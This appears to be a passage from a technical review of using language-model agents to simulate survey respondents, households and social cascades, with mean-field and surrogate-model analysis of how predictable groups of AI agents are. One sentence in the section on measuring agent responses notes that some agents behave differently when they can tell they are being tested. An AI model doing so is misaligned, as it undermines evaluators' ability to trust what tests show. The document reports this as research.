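Pollsters have found similar problems. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), from a team at the Pew Research Center, reports that synthetic surveys estimated American opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), part of the same research, reports that the simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and gave some answers almost unanimously. A simulation built from these respondents would therefore start with groups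 whose opinions differ too much.

How well language-model agents reproduce people's answers depends heavily on the question. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, tested a system called THESEUS against real polls. It came within 2.1 percentage points on approval of President Trump and 1.8 points on which party people would support for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions it was off by as much as 12.8 points. Pollsters ask about presidential approval constantly and publish the results, so a model can learn the approximate answer without being able to predict what people think about new questions.

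Elections provide a stricter test, because nobody can look up the result in advance. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared synthetic survey data with polling averages in 14 races. The synthetic data had a root mean squared error of 8.3 points on the margin between the two parties, compared with 6.4 points for the polling averages. The accuracy of such simulations also matters commercially. Peng and colleagues note that Simile, a company based on Park's work, has raised $100 million, and that Aaru, another seller of simulated research, has raised money at a headline valuation of $1 billion.

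Verasight, which also published the work by Morris and colleagues, sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in both results. Fourteen races in one year are also a small sample, since polls in the same year often err in the same direction. Still, the synthetic data did not beat the polls, which they had to do to add anything to the forecast.

### Predicting the results of experiments

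The most impressive results come from predicting how changing what people read or see affects their answers. Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, collected 70 experiments embedded in nationally representative US surveys, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. For each version of the material in an experiment, they prompted GPT-4 to answer as a representative sample of Americans would. They then estimated the effect by subtracting the simulated answers in one condition from those in another.

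The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. The correlation remained high for studies that nobody had published or posted by the end of the model's training data, so the model's recall of known results cannot explain it. An earlier working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of effects.

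GPT-4 can correctly estimate the difference between two experimental conditions despite misjudging individuals, because an error that affects both conditions equally cancels out when one result is subtracted from the other. For example, if the simulated public is ten points too favourable to a policy whichever message it reads, the estimated difference between two messages can still be right.

But the model systematically overestimated the size of the effects. Suppose three messages raise support by 1, 2 and 3 points, and the model predicts 2, 4 and 6. The predictions correlate perfectly with the real effects, but each is twice as large. A campaign could use these predictions to choose a message, but not to estimate how many votes it would win.

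The correlations were also lower for a second collection of 15 megastudies, which test many interventions at once, but were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

Language models seem to be less accurate when the effect of one factor depends on another. *The AI interviewer* describes a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interaction effects. A discount that attracts poor customers but not rich ones would be an interaction effect in this statistical sense. This weakness could matter a great deal in a simulated society, where agents with different histories keep meeting new combinations of circumstances.

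### Twelve million simulated households

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *S2-MAS*, used a language model to make decisions on a far larger scale. They built 500 million synthetic household profiles from survey data and ran a purchasing experiment on 12 million of them. They trained a small model, YN-mini, on 2.93 million financial examples to choose between listed options, and used it to make the households' decisions.

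Each household considered a purchase twice, once at a price of 20,000 yuan and once at 30,000, with a credit limit equal to the price. It could defer the purchase or finance half or all of it over 24 months at 5 per cent interest. A separate program then calculated the household's spending, cash and debt for the next twelve months. The 24 million decisions took just under four hours on 14 graphics processors. Raising the price and the credit limit together increased average consumption by 2,887 yuan and the household default rate by 1.7 percentage points.

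On financial questions from real surveys, YN-mini chose the recorded answer 74.6 per cent of the time. Always choosing the most common answer in the training data would have been right 71.8 per cent of the time. General-purpose models, including recent ones, did worse than that rule. GPT-6 Astra scored 69.3 per cent on a subset of the questions where YN-mini scored 74.7. The rule never predicts an unusual answer, and YN-mini's advantage was larger on a measure that gives rare answers more weight.

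Unlike the digital twins, YN-mini was more accurate when given the right household profile. On 20,000 of the questions, its accuracy was 74.4 per cent with the right profile, 71.2 per cent with no profile and 69.6 per cent with another household's.

Two other results cast doubt on the purchasing experiment. All 2,364,307 households whose main decision maker was 65 or older deferred the purchase at both prices, and Li and colleagues recommend checking this result against real behaviour before using it to forecast demand. In a smaller trial, they raised the price and credit limit by half and described the same finances in either English or Chinese. Average consumption rose by 17,148 yuan when the description was in English and by 1,194 yuan when it was in Chinese. A population of 12 million makes the random error in an average tiny, but it does not reduce errors like these.

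The team also compared simulated spending with real spending for 1,060 urban Chinese households around a 2018 income tax cut. Every forecast of annual consumption used each household's earlier spending for the first eight months and a simulation for the last four. The simplest alternative was to assume that annual spending would stay the same.

| Forecasting method | Average error per household (yuan) | Average forecast (yuan) |
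|---|---|---|
| Assume spending stays the same | 52,421 | not reported |
| Households that plan spending optimally | 53,128 | 92,840 |
| YN-master-9B, the largest trained model | 51,312 | 79,746 |
| YN-Lite-4B, a mid-sized trained model | 53,990 | 90,544 |
| YN-mini, the model used for the 12 million households | 72,430 | 116,041 |

Actual spending averaged 99,301 yuan. The best model's error was only 2 per cent lower than the error from assuming no change, and its average forecast was 20 per cent too low. YN-mini's error was 38 per cent higher than this baseline. YN-mini had to choose among 33 levels of spending each month, a different task from the one in the purchasing experiment, but this is the only check of its decisions against what households later spent. Li and colleagues have not shown that the models' training data excluded the 1,060 households.

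The tax cut gave the average household an extra 221 yuan over three months. In response, the average household simulated with YN-master-9B spent 904 yuan less, while the optimally planning households spent 250 yuan more. YN-master-9B had the lowest error on annual spending, but its simulated response to the tax cut was less believable than that of the optimally planning households.

### From individuals to a society

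The 12 million households in Li and colleagues' simulation never interact. One family's loan does not change what the bank offers the next, and no family's purchase becomes another's wages. The simulation is closer to a very large survey with detailed accounts attached than to the Austrian model, where household spending became firms' sales and those sales influenced hiring.

In most of the studies of digital twins and experiments, people answered on their own, and so did the agents representing them. At best, these tests validate one input, the agents' behaviour, and only for situations the researchers described in advance. They do not test a forecast of what a society will do.

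In *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) give the name "micro-to-macro validity gap" to the way flaws in individual agents can spread, grow or produce an artificial consensus once the agents interact. Errors may also cancel out, but there is a proof that small individual errors can accumulate.

A simulation can get people's average willingness to act exactly right and still predict the wrong outcome. In a classic example by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, a hundred people are deciding whether to join a riot. The first will join if nobody else has, the second if one person has, the third if two have, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and eventually all hundred join. Now suppose that simulated agents have the same average threshold, 49.5, but half the spread. The most willing agent now waits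 for 25 others, so nobody joins. Checking the average threshold would not reveal the error. Digital twins also vary less than the people they represent, although how much this matters depends on the situation.

Even a simulation with perfect agents can be wrong, because rules and institutions also affect the outcome. Suppose that 40 voters prefer candidate A, 35 prefer B, and 25 prefer C with B as their second choice. A wins if the candidate with the most votes takes office, but B wins 60 to 40 if there is a runoff. A simulation could reproduce every voter's preferences and still predict the wrong winner if it used the wrong voting rule.

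Li and Tao make the same argument about online platforms, markets and law enforcement, where what people see, what they can do and what they gain from it often matter more than what they say to one another. They therefore want modellers to state who can affect whom, in what order agents act, and how the environment changes in response, and to test these assumptions too. Otherwise a modeller may try to simulate a change to a platform's ranking algorithm by mentioning it in the agents' prompts, although the real change would alter which posts people see.

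Current practice falls well short of this. Li and Tao report that much of the literature presents a few selected conversations as evidence of realism, with little attention to how results vary between runs. Zhao and colleagues cite a review that similarly found most studies relied mainly on believability. In *SOCIOVERSE2*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) list 11 earlier simulation platforms and classify only four as aiming to match real data. Their own platform includes a more demanding test, in which simulated households and firms estimate economic indices for dates after the language model's training data end.

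A precise environment can also make a simulation look better validated than it is, which Taillandier and colleagues call "physics washing". For example, the household ledger in *S2-MAS* is correct to the cent, but this isn't evidence that a real family would have chosen the loan.

### The dispute over policy use

Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, argue that governments should not rely on these simulations without strict safeguards. One reason is that nobody can check a forecast for a policy that no government adopted, such as CovidSim's projection for doing nothing. This problem is serious, but randomised experiments like those in Ashokkumar's archive reduce it because they measure outcomes under more than one condition.

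Luo and colleagues also worry about accurate simulations. A model of how immigrants respond to policy could help a government design better services, or help it find the most effective way to drive them out. They propose three preconditions:

- Policymakers should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results.
- The people a simulation represents should help to design it, check it and interpret it.
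- Somebody identifiable should be accountable for each decision, and whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation.

These conditions concern legitimacy more than accuracy, although people are well placed to notice when a simulation misrepresents how their own community behaves.

*Human-Simulation Interaction* proposes using the simulations to look for possibilities that policymakers had missed, rather than to make predictions. If runs produce different results, policymakers can learn something about what the outcome depends on. The paper acknowledges that exploring with language models is harder than with a model like Schelling's, where the user can change one number and see what happens. It also acknowledges that exploration can create false confidence.

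Exploratory simulation still requires some accuracy. Language models favour probable responses, so the simulation may leave out the unusual reactions that a policymaker most needs to know about. Luo and colleagues add that even a provisional result can gain authority once it enters the official record, and later modellers may calibrate their work against it. A government can easily end up treating the results as a forecast, even if it asked only for possibilities.

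Taillandier and colleagues would let the evidence required of language-model agents depend on how the agents are used. They see high value in games and training exercises, where the agents mainly have to be convincing. They would accept exploratory use if the main pattern persists when the random seed, prompt wording and language model change, and if evidence could show the pattern to be wrong. For causal explanations, they would give the language model a limited role inside a conventional simulation with explicit rules, and test each part. They consider precise numerical forecasts unsupported, at least for general-purpose models used without such constraints.

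Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues argued in 2025 that simulating people with language models is a promising research method. In Stanford HAI's *social science moves in silico*, Anthis says that rough methods have already produced promising results and that another year could bring substantial improvements. Later evidence gives this view some support, since fine-tuning has helped and predictions of experimental effects are good enough to be useful. But digital twins still represent individuals poorly, and the synthetic polls of 2026 did not outperform ordinary polls.

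*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) proposes a more modest approach, which is to combine human and simulated responses. One way is to survey a few hundred people, simulate the same people, and measure the average error. If the simulation overstates support for a policy by 8 points, and a much larger simulated sample shows 60 per cent support, the researcher would correct the estimate to 52 per cent. This works for group averages on questions that people can answer today. It cannot correct a forecast of how people will influence one another, because people who answer a survey separately provide no data on that.

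## Predicting how a post spreads through a network of AI agents

The digital twins and simulated voters mostly answered independently. One reason nobody has gone much beyond this is that, outside small experiments, researchers can rarely measure how a person responds to what other people do. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, argue that AI agents remove this obstacle. A researcher can put an agent in the same situation hundreds of times, then change only one detail, such as how many contacts have shared a post.

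An AI agent without memory can be asked the same question 200 times without its earlier answers affecting later ones, and the same prompt gives the same response probabilities in a test as in a live population. A person would remember the earlier answers and might behave differently in a laboratory. The prompts must be truly identical, though, because some agents behave differently when they can tell that they are in a test.

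### A thousand agents and four posts

Baumann and Starnini tried to predict how a post spreads through simulated social networks of 1,000 agents, all running mistral:7b, a small language model that anyone can download. In each prompt, they told an agent that it was a social media user trying to maximise engagement. They then showed it a short political post, stated how many of the accounts it followed supported the post, and asked it to answer yes or no on whether to share it.

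In each run, a random fraction of the agents shared the post at the start. In each round that followed, contacts of the agents that had just shared it decided whether to share it too, and their shares exposed more agents. An agent that declined could reconsider whenever another of its contacts shared the post, but an agent that had shared it could not undo that. The run ended when a round produced no new sharers. Researchers call this kind of spread a cascade.

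There were three kinds of network:

- A sparse random network, in which agents had two contacts on average.
- A denser random network, with an average of five.
- An unequal network, with an average of about six. Most agents had three to five contacts, but a few hubs had far more, up to 155.

For each post and network, the pair ran 100 cascades at each of 12 starting fractions (nine in one case). They defined the tipping point as the starting fraction at which half the agents ended up sharing the post.

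### Measuring one agent

The response function here is f(m,k), the probability that an agent shares the post when m of its k contacts have shared it. Baumann and Starnini estimated it by sending the exact prompt from the simulation 200 times for each post and each combination of m and k. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared the gun-rights post, the agent agreed to share it 82 per cent of the time, so f(1,3) = 0.82. For the other three posts, f(1,3) was between 0.02 and 0.23.

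Measuring 147 different numbers of contacts took about two million queries per post, almost all of them for the hubs. No agent on the two random networks had more than 18 contacts, and covering every situation up to 18 contacts takes only about 34,000 queries (171 situations with 200 queries each). Two million queries would be enough to simulate up to 2,000 large cascades directly, since nearly every agent in a large cascade makes at least one decision. The measurement is worthwhile mainly because the forecaster can reuse it on other networks.

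### From one decision to a whole cascade

An agent may get several chances to share, so f alone does not give the probability that it eventually does. Suppose an agent has three contacts, and its probability of sharing is 0.2 when one of them has shared, 0.5 when two have and 0.8 when all three have. Its decisions are independent, because it does not remember the earlier ones. The probability that it declines all three times is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08, and the probability that it has shared by the end is 0.92. In general, an agent that ends up with m sharing contacts has had m chances, and the probability that it has shared is

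F(m,k) = 1 − ∏ (1 − f(m′,k)),

where ∏ means multiplying together the terms for m′ = 1, 2 and so on up to m. Baumann and Starnini call F the effective response. It does not depend on the order in which the contacts shared, which makes the rest of the calculation much easier.

The next step is to work out how many contacts will have shared, which depends on what their own contacts did. Let q be the probability that a link chosen at random leads to an agent that ends up sharing. That agent either shared at the start or did so later because of its other contacts, each of which shares with the same probability q. So q has to satisfy

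q = ρ + (1 − ρ) × Σ w(k) A(k,q).

Here ρ is the starting fraction, and w(k) is the proportion of links that lead to an agent with k contacts. A(k,q) is the probability that such an agent is persuaded by its other k − 1 contacts:

A(k,q) = Σ C(k−1, m) × q^m × (1−q)^(k−1−m) × F(m,k).

The sum runs over every possible number m of sharing contacts, and C(k−1, m) counts the ways to choose which m contacts share. This is a self-consistency equation because q appears on both sides. One solves it by starting with q = 0, calculating the right-hand side, using the result as the new q, and repeating until q stops changing.

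Suppose 5 per cent of agents share at the start, and every agent has three contacts and the probabilities above. F is then 0.2 for one sharing contact and 0.6 for two, so the equation becomes

q = 0.05 + 0.95 × [2q(1−q) × 0.2 + q² × 0.6].

The successive values are 0, 0.05, 0.070 and 0.077, and they settle at about 0.083. A similar sum over all three contacts of each agent gives a final cascade size of about 10 per cent of the population, twice the post's initial audience.

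This is a mean-field calculation, which replaces each agent's particular contacts with average ones. It works best when an agent's contacts are rarely connected to each other. In real social networks they are often connected to each other, and Baumann and Starnini expect the theory to lose accuracy there.

The table shows the tipping points that the theory predicts from the measured responses.

| Post | f(1,3) | Sparse random network | Denser random network | Unequal network |
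|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Migration must be limited." | 0.20 | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| "Migration must be stopped." | 0.02 | above 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| "The police should be defunded." | 0.23 | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." | 0.82 | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

In the full simulations, where the language model made every decision, the tipping points were close to the predictions, ranging from 5.9 to 20.6 per cent on the denser random network and from 5.6 to 14.7 per cent on the unequal one. The largest relative error was for the gun-rights post on the sparse network, which reached half the agents only when it started with about 3 per cent of them, roughly twice the prediction. Baumann and Starnini attribute the deviations near tipping points to the limited size of the networks.

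### The input that mattered

An agent's likelihood of sharing a post depended on how many contacts it had, as well as on the fraction of them who had shared. Recording only the fraction would require far fewer measurements, but it would treat 2 sharers among 10 contacts the same as 20 among 100. With 2 of 10 contacts sharing, an agent shared at most 1 per cent of the time, whichever post it saw, whereas with 20 of 100 it shared between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post. Agents with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once about 30 per cent of those contacts had, while agents with 152 contacts did so at about 10 per cent.

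To test the effect of ignoring how many contacts an agent has, Baumann and Starnini averaged the response curves for all the numbers of contacts that occurred in a network and used the average for every agent. For the gun-rights post on the sparse network, the averaged curve gives a sharing probability of 0.45 when a third of an agent's contacts have shared, whereas the measured f(1,3) is 0.82. Cascades on this network grow through agents with few contacts, so the error falls on the agents that most affect the prediction. The predicted cascade jumps to about 73 per cent of the agents with the measured responses, but with the average there is no such jump and the predicted size is too low by up to half the population.

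On the unequal network, the averaged model erred in the opposite direction. Only 11 per cent of agents there have ten or more contacts, but their curves make up 94 per cent of the average, and they share most readily. The averaged model therefore predicts that a post starting with 1 per cent of agents or fewer would spread through the whole network, whereas under the measured responses it would have to start with 4 to 13 per cent. Across starting fractions from 0.5 to 30 per cent, the averaged model's predicted cascade size differed from the prediction based on the full measurement by an average of 17 to 38 per cent of all agents, depending on the post.

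When Baumann and Starnini weighted each curve by how many agents it applied to, instead of counting every curve equally, the mean error over all posts and networks fell from 0.14 to 0.09, which is still large. Giving every agent the response of an agent with 155 contacts was generally worse than using any average. Applying that response to the fraction of contacts sharing the post made every cascade take off, while applying it to the number of contacts sharing the post meant that hardly any agent shared after the start.

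No simple correction would fix this. On the denser random network, three of the posts depended almost equally on the number of contacts, but their errors were 0.04, 0.07 and 0.11. The error depends on whether the average is wrong in the situations that agents meet during the cascade. If every agent has the same number of contacts, the average is exact and the shortcut adds no error.

People may not behave this way. Baumann and Starnini cite a study of Skype users in which the fraction of contacts needed to persuade someone did not appear to depend on how many contacts that person had. A simulation that used these agents to represent people could therefore mispredict how a post spreads, even with perfect measurements of the agents.

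### Errors near a tipping point

The self-consistency equation also shows how a small error in the measured response can grow. Write G(q) for its right-hand side, and G′ for the slope of G at the solution. G′ is the number of further links that come to lead to a sharing agent, on average, for each extra one that does. If an error in the response adds one such link by mistake, that link adds G′ more, those add G′² more, and so on. The total is

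1 + G′ + G′² + … = 1/(1 − G′).

Baumann and Starnini call this the susceptibility. A forecaster can use it to work out how accurate the response has to be. The last column below shows the largest error in G that keeps the error in q within 5 percentage points.

| G′ | Error multiplied by | Acceptable error in G (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.05 |

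At the tipping point, G′ reaches 1 and the multiplier becomes infinite. With 200 queries, a measured probability near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.035, and reducing that to 0.0035 would take 100 times as many queries, or about 200 million per post. Random errors in different situations partly cancel, so a forecaster might not need all of these queries, but more queries would not fix a systematic error such as ignoring the number of contacts.

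The multiplier comes from a first-order approximation, which treats G as a straight line near the solution. It is fairly reliable when the correct and mistaken cascades stay close together. On the denser random network, it predicted how far averaging would shift each tipping point to within about 10 per cent. On the sparse one, it overstated by about a third the largest error it could handle. It fails when one cascade has spread through most of the network and the other has not, as happened on the unequal network and with the gun-rights post on the sparse one. The multiplier can then turn an error of 2 points in G into an error of 200 points in q, which is impossible. In such cases the forecaster has to solve the full equation twice, once with each response.

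This sensitivity also appears in models of human crowds. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined a riot of 100 people, then changed one person who would join after one other so that they waited for two. The riot shrank to one person. Real behaviour is less mechanical, and Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, found that a little randomness in individual decisions made the outcome much less sensitive to such changes, because a cascade no longer depended on one person acting at the right moment. LLM agents are random in a similar way, though the comparison is not exact because people in Macy and Evtushenko's model could also change their minds and leave.

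Near a tipping point, individual cascades also vary too much to be predicted from their average size, and no measurement can solve this. Baumann and Starnini predict the average size of many cascades. In most of their settings, that average is almost as good as a prediction for a single cascade. The typical standard error of the average over 100 runs was 0.001, which means that individual runs differed by only about 1 per cent of the population. At the tipping points, where the average size jumps, the standard error reached 0.04, so individual runs differed by about 40 per cent of the population. Some cascades took off and others did not, so the average was not close to the size of either kind.

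### How much the agreement proves

The close match between the predictions and the full simulations is mostly to be expected, as Baumann and Starnini say. The agents had no memory, each decision depended only on the post, m and k, and the probability of sharing had been measured for every combination that could occur. Replacing an agent with a random draw that shares with probability f(m,k) should therefore change only the computation required. The match shows that the mean-field theory is a good approximation on these networks, but it is weak evidence that more complicated agents will be predictable. The failure of the averaged responses is more informative, because it shows that leaving out one number plainly visible in the prompt was enough to ruin the forecast.

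Even so, the post about defunding the police did not fit well. It spread slightly more easily in the full simulations than its measured response predicted, and on both random networks the result was closer to the averaged model than to the supposedly complete one. The post about limiting migration deviated in the same direction, but by less. Sampling error in f is one possible cause, since only a few combinations of m and k matter when agents have few contacts. Whatever the cause, an apparently complete description of an agent can still leave a visible error in the forecast.

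The experiment also used only one language model, one prompt and four posts. Baumann and Starnini did not test whether rewording the gun-rights post would change the unusual response to it. Their method could be used to test this, but each new model or wording requires another set of queries.

Forecasts of human cascades have been much less accurate. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) used data on hundreds of millions of tweets to predict how often Twitter users would share a link. Their best model explained 48 per cent of the variation. They then simulated a similar network in which they knew how infectious each post was. With an error of 20 per cent added to their estimate of infectiousness, they could still explain 80 per cent of the variation in cascade size, but with an error of 30 per cent they could explain less than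 60 per cent. Martin and colleagues had a harder task because they were predicting individual cascades, each started by one user. Anyone forecasting the spread of a particular AI agent's post would face the same difficulty, however well they had measured the agents.

### Groups in which everyone sees everyone

A forecaster needs far fewer measurements when all the agents see the same thing. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of 50 agents, using nine language models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. At each step, one agent saw a list of everyone else's current opinions and chose which opinion in the pair to support. The agents had no memory and could not see their own previous choice.

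Let x be the balance of opinion, which is 1 if everyone supports the first opinion, −1 if everyone supports the second, and 0 if the group is evenly split. For almost every model and pair, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion followed the same S-shaped curve:

P(x) = ½ [tanh(β(x + h)) + 1].

The curve has only two parameters. β measures how strongly the agents follow the majority, and h measures their bias towards one opinion. The group settles where the balance of opinion reproduces itself:

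x = tanh[β(x + h)].

If β is greater than 1 and the bias is small enough, this equation has two stable solutions, one on each side. The group can then remain on the side its members would not have chosen from an even start, which is what De Marzo and colleagues call collective misalignment. The largest bias that allows this is

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2 this comes to about 0.27. With that much bias, an agent facing an evenly split group would choose its favoured opinion about 74 per cent of the time. Yet with slightly less bias, a group that began almost united behind the other opinion could stay there indefinitely.

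The team tested this boundary on 20 pairs of opinions for each model, with ten runs per pair. Each run started with 95 per cent of agents holding the disfavoured opinion. The boundary correctly separated the groups that stayed with that opinion from those that returned to the favoured one. This was a real prediction of group behaviour, since the parameters came from how individual agents responded.

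The researchers also predicted how many stubborn agents, which never change their opinion, would be needed to change a group's opinion, and the predictions were close to the observed numbers on average. In one group of 50 agents running Google's Gemma 3 27B, 35 stubborn agents moved the others from supporting gender self-identification to supporting classification by biological sex, and the others kept their new view after the stubborn agents left. Even 225 stubborn agents could not permanently turn a similar group against renewable energy. Two groups of identical agents can hold opposite opinions for as long as they are observed, so a forecaster needs to know a group's history as well as its current members.

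In tests of five wordings of the prompt, the curve kept its shape, but β and h changed enough that some pairs near the boundary could switch between one stable outcome and two.

Researchers are less sure how group size affects these agents. De Marzo (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, reported that agents follow the majority less strongly as the group grows, until they can no longer coordinate. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, reproduced this decline with GPT-4o, but it disappeared when the prompt gave the number of supporters on each side. This suggests that the model had trouble counting a long list. Baumann and Starnini describe their finding about the number of contacts as consistent with De Marzo's, but their prompt already gave the count, so the two effects probably have different causes. In the newer work by De Marzo and colleagues, agents followed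 the majority about as strongly, or slightly more strongly, as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents.

Itkin also gives a general reason why two parameters are enough for De Marzo's groups while Baumann and Starnini needed about ten thousand measured probabilities per post. When every agent responds to the same population-wide number, one average agent can represent them all, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of agents N grows. But if agents see only their own contacts, some error remains however large the population is.

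### Agents that remember

Most deployed agents remember at least some of what has happened to them, so their responses depend on more than the present situation. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) showed that if this memory is limited, a forecaster can measure how agents respond to each possible memory. Agents met in random pairs and scored points if they both chose the same word from two options. Each agent remembered its most recent meetings, including what both agents had chosen. Flint and colleagues obtained the language model's probability of choosing each word for every possible memory, then used these probabilities to simulate large populations. The results closely matched runs in which the language model made each choice.

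The table grows very fast as agents remember more meetings. With two words, each meeting has four possible results, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible memories of five meetings and over a million of ten. Nobody could list every possible memory of an agent that keeps notes in ordinary prose. The method also assumes that an agent's responses stay fixed, which is not true of agents that keep learning.

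Forecasts could be more precise for larger populations. In small groups, early chance events often decided which word won, so even a perfect table could give only each word's chance of winning. For one pair of words, the word that won every run in the largest of four populations won 63 per cent of runs in the smallest. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

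Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, then put agents with these measured responses on networks of up to 100,000 agents. Baumann and Starnini object that this assumes an agent responds the same way wherever it is in the network. The objection matters less here than in Baumann and Starnini's own experiment, because the agents here saw only their recent meetings, not how many contacts they had.

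In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and words that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. The network mattered much more when Passaro and colleagues added agents committed to overturning an established word. On the most unequal network, the committed agents typically had to make up 3 per cent of the population to overturn the word if they were in the best-connected positions, 16 per cent if they were placed at random, and 35 per cent if they were in the least-connected positions. Someone who knew exactly how every agent behaved, but not where the committed agents were, could therefore misjudge the number needed by a factor of more than ten.

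## Predicting opinion change in groups of AI agents

Baumann and Starnini could measure their agents almost completely because each decision depended only on a post and two numbers. Agents that argue with each other in ordinary language are harder to measure, since nobody can list every message they might read. A forecaster can instead record some groups of agents, fit a surrogate model to the recordings, and use it to simulate other groups.

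The easiest way to judge such a surrogate is to check how well it predicts what each agent does next. Better predictions of individuals often give better forecasts of the group, but not always.

### Thirty-two agents arguing

*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) studies 9,600 groups of 32 agents. Each group discussed one question with two possible answers, either a competition mathematics problem or a political statement to agree or disagree with. In the political groups, each agent had a persona based on a real person from the Twin-2K-500 data set. In the mathematics groups, each agent saw the worked solution to a different problem, which gave it some expertise of its own. All agents in a group ran on the same small language model, a version of GPT, Gemma, Qwen or Llama.

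A fixed network determined which agents exchanged messages and labelled each connection friendly or unfriendly. Each agent first gave an opinion without hearing from the others. In each of the next eight rounds, it read the latest messages from its friendly and unfriendly contacts, gave an opinion again and wrote a short message defending it. To reduce noise, the team sampled every opinion five times and took the majority. This required almost 14 million votes, not counting the messages, so a surrogate would be useful.

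Agents usually began with weak opinions and became more certain as they talked. In the mathematics groups, the majority switched from the wrong answer to the correct one more often than the reverse. In the political groups, opinion drifted to the right with three of the four language models.

El and colleagues took their surrogate from the physics of magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbours. The probability that an agent agrees in the next round is

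P(agree) = 1/(1 + e^(−h)), where h = aF + bU + g.

F is the number of friendly contacts who agree minus the number who disagree, and U is the same count for unfriendly contacts. The agent's own leaning, g, comes from its persona and the question. Suppose a is 1 and an agent with no leaning has three friendly contacts and no unfriendly ones. If two contacts agree and one disagrees, h is 1 and the agent agrees with probability 0.73.

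The fitted values of a ranged from about 1 to 3, and those of b from −0.5 to 0.7. Agents therefore followed friendly contacts much more strongly than they moved away from unfriendly ones. In six of the eight combinations of language model and question type, b was positive, so agents also moved slightly towards unfriendly contacts.

### One round ahead or all eight

There are two ways to test this surrogate. In a one-step test, it predicts each round from the real opinions in the previous round. In a free-running forecast, it receives only the opening opinions and predicts all eight rounds, using each prediction as the input for the next.

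Errors can accumulate in a free-running forecast because each prediction starts from the previous one, whereas a one-step test starts each prediction from the agents' actual opinions. Suppose half of a group agrees with a statement, half disagrees, and nobody ever changes their mind. A surrogate gives each disagreeing agent a 2 per cent chance of switching to agreement in each round, and never has agreeing agents switch back. In a one-step test, it assigns an average probability of 99 per cent to the correct opinion, but its free-running forecast is that 57 per cent of the group will agree after eight rounds and 93 per cent after a hundred.

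El and colleagues used an accuracy measure that gives equal weight to changes of opinion and non-changes, so copying the current opinion scores 50 per cent in a one-step test. Their surrogate scored 75 to 86 per cent in one-step tests, but only 61 to 77 per cent when running freely. For Qwen on mathematics questions, accuracy fell from 86 to 66 per cent. Predicting that every agent would keep its opening opinion scored 54 per cent.

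The surrogate did better at forecasting the mix of group outcomes. El and colleagues sorted the groups by what happened to the majority, such as whether it lasted, dissolved or changed sides. The simulated share of each outcome was typically within 3 percentage points of the real share for mathematics and within 5 for politics. The surrogate made too many individual agents switch back and forth, but these errors largely cancelled out. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports a similar mismatch between group and individual results when language models stand in for people in social dilemmas.

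Chance still limited forecasts of particular groups. El and colleagues ran groups four times with the same agents, networks and questions, and the outcomes often differed.

### How individual errors add up

Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, reanalysed these recordings and set out what accurate predictions of individuals can guarantee about a group. The argument starts with D, the total KL divergence between the real group and the surrogate. Let P be the true probability of a complete history of the group (every agent's opinion in every round), and let Q be the surrogate's probability for the same history. D is the average of ln(P/Q) over the histories the real group produces.

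The probability of a history is the probability of its first round, times the probability of its second round given the first, and so on. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so if both groups start from the same opinions, D is the sum of the average divergences in each round.

Within a round, the surrogate draws each agent's next opinion independently. If the real agents also choose independently, given the history so far, the divergence for the round is the sum of the divergences for each agent. If their choices are correlated, the surrogate misses this too, which adds a further term C. For example, several agents might read the same persuasive message and change their minds together, while the surrogate sees only who agrees and who doesn't. The total is therefore

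D = sum over rounds of (sum over agents of individual divergence + C),

with every term averaged over the real group's histories.

The last step uses a standard result called Pinsker's inequality. If the divergence between P and Q is D, the probabilities they give to any event differ by at most √(D/2). The average of any group quantity therefore satisfies

error ≤ range × √(D/2),

where the range is the difference between the largest and smallest values the quantity can take.

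Suppose a forecaster wants to guarantee that the expected share of agents who agree is correct to within 5 percentage points. A share lies between 0 and 1, so √(D/2) must be at most 0.05, and D at most 0.005 nats. With 32 agents, eight rounds and no correlation term, this total is divided among 256 decisions, which leaves about 0.00002 nats for each. When the true probability is one half, an error of δ produces a divergence of about 2δ², so each probability must be correct to within about 0.3 percentage points.

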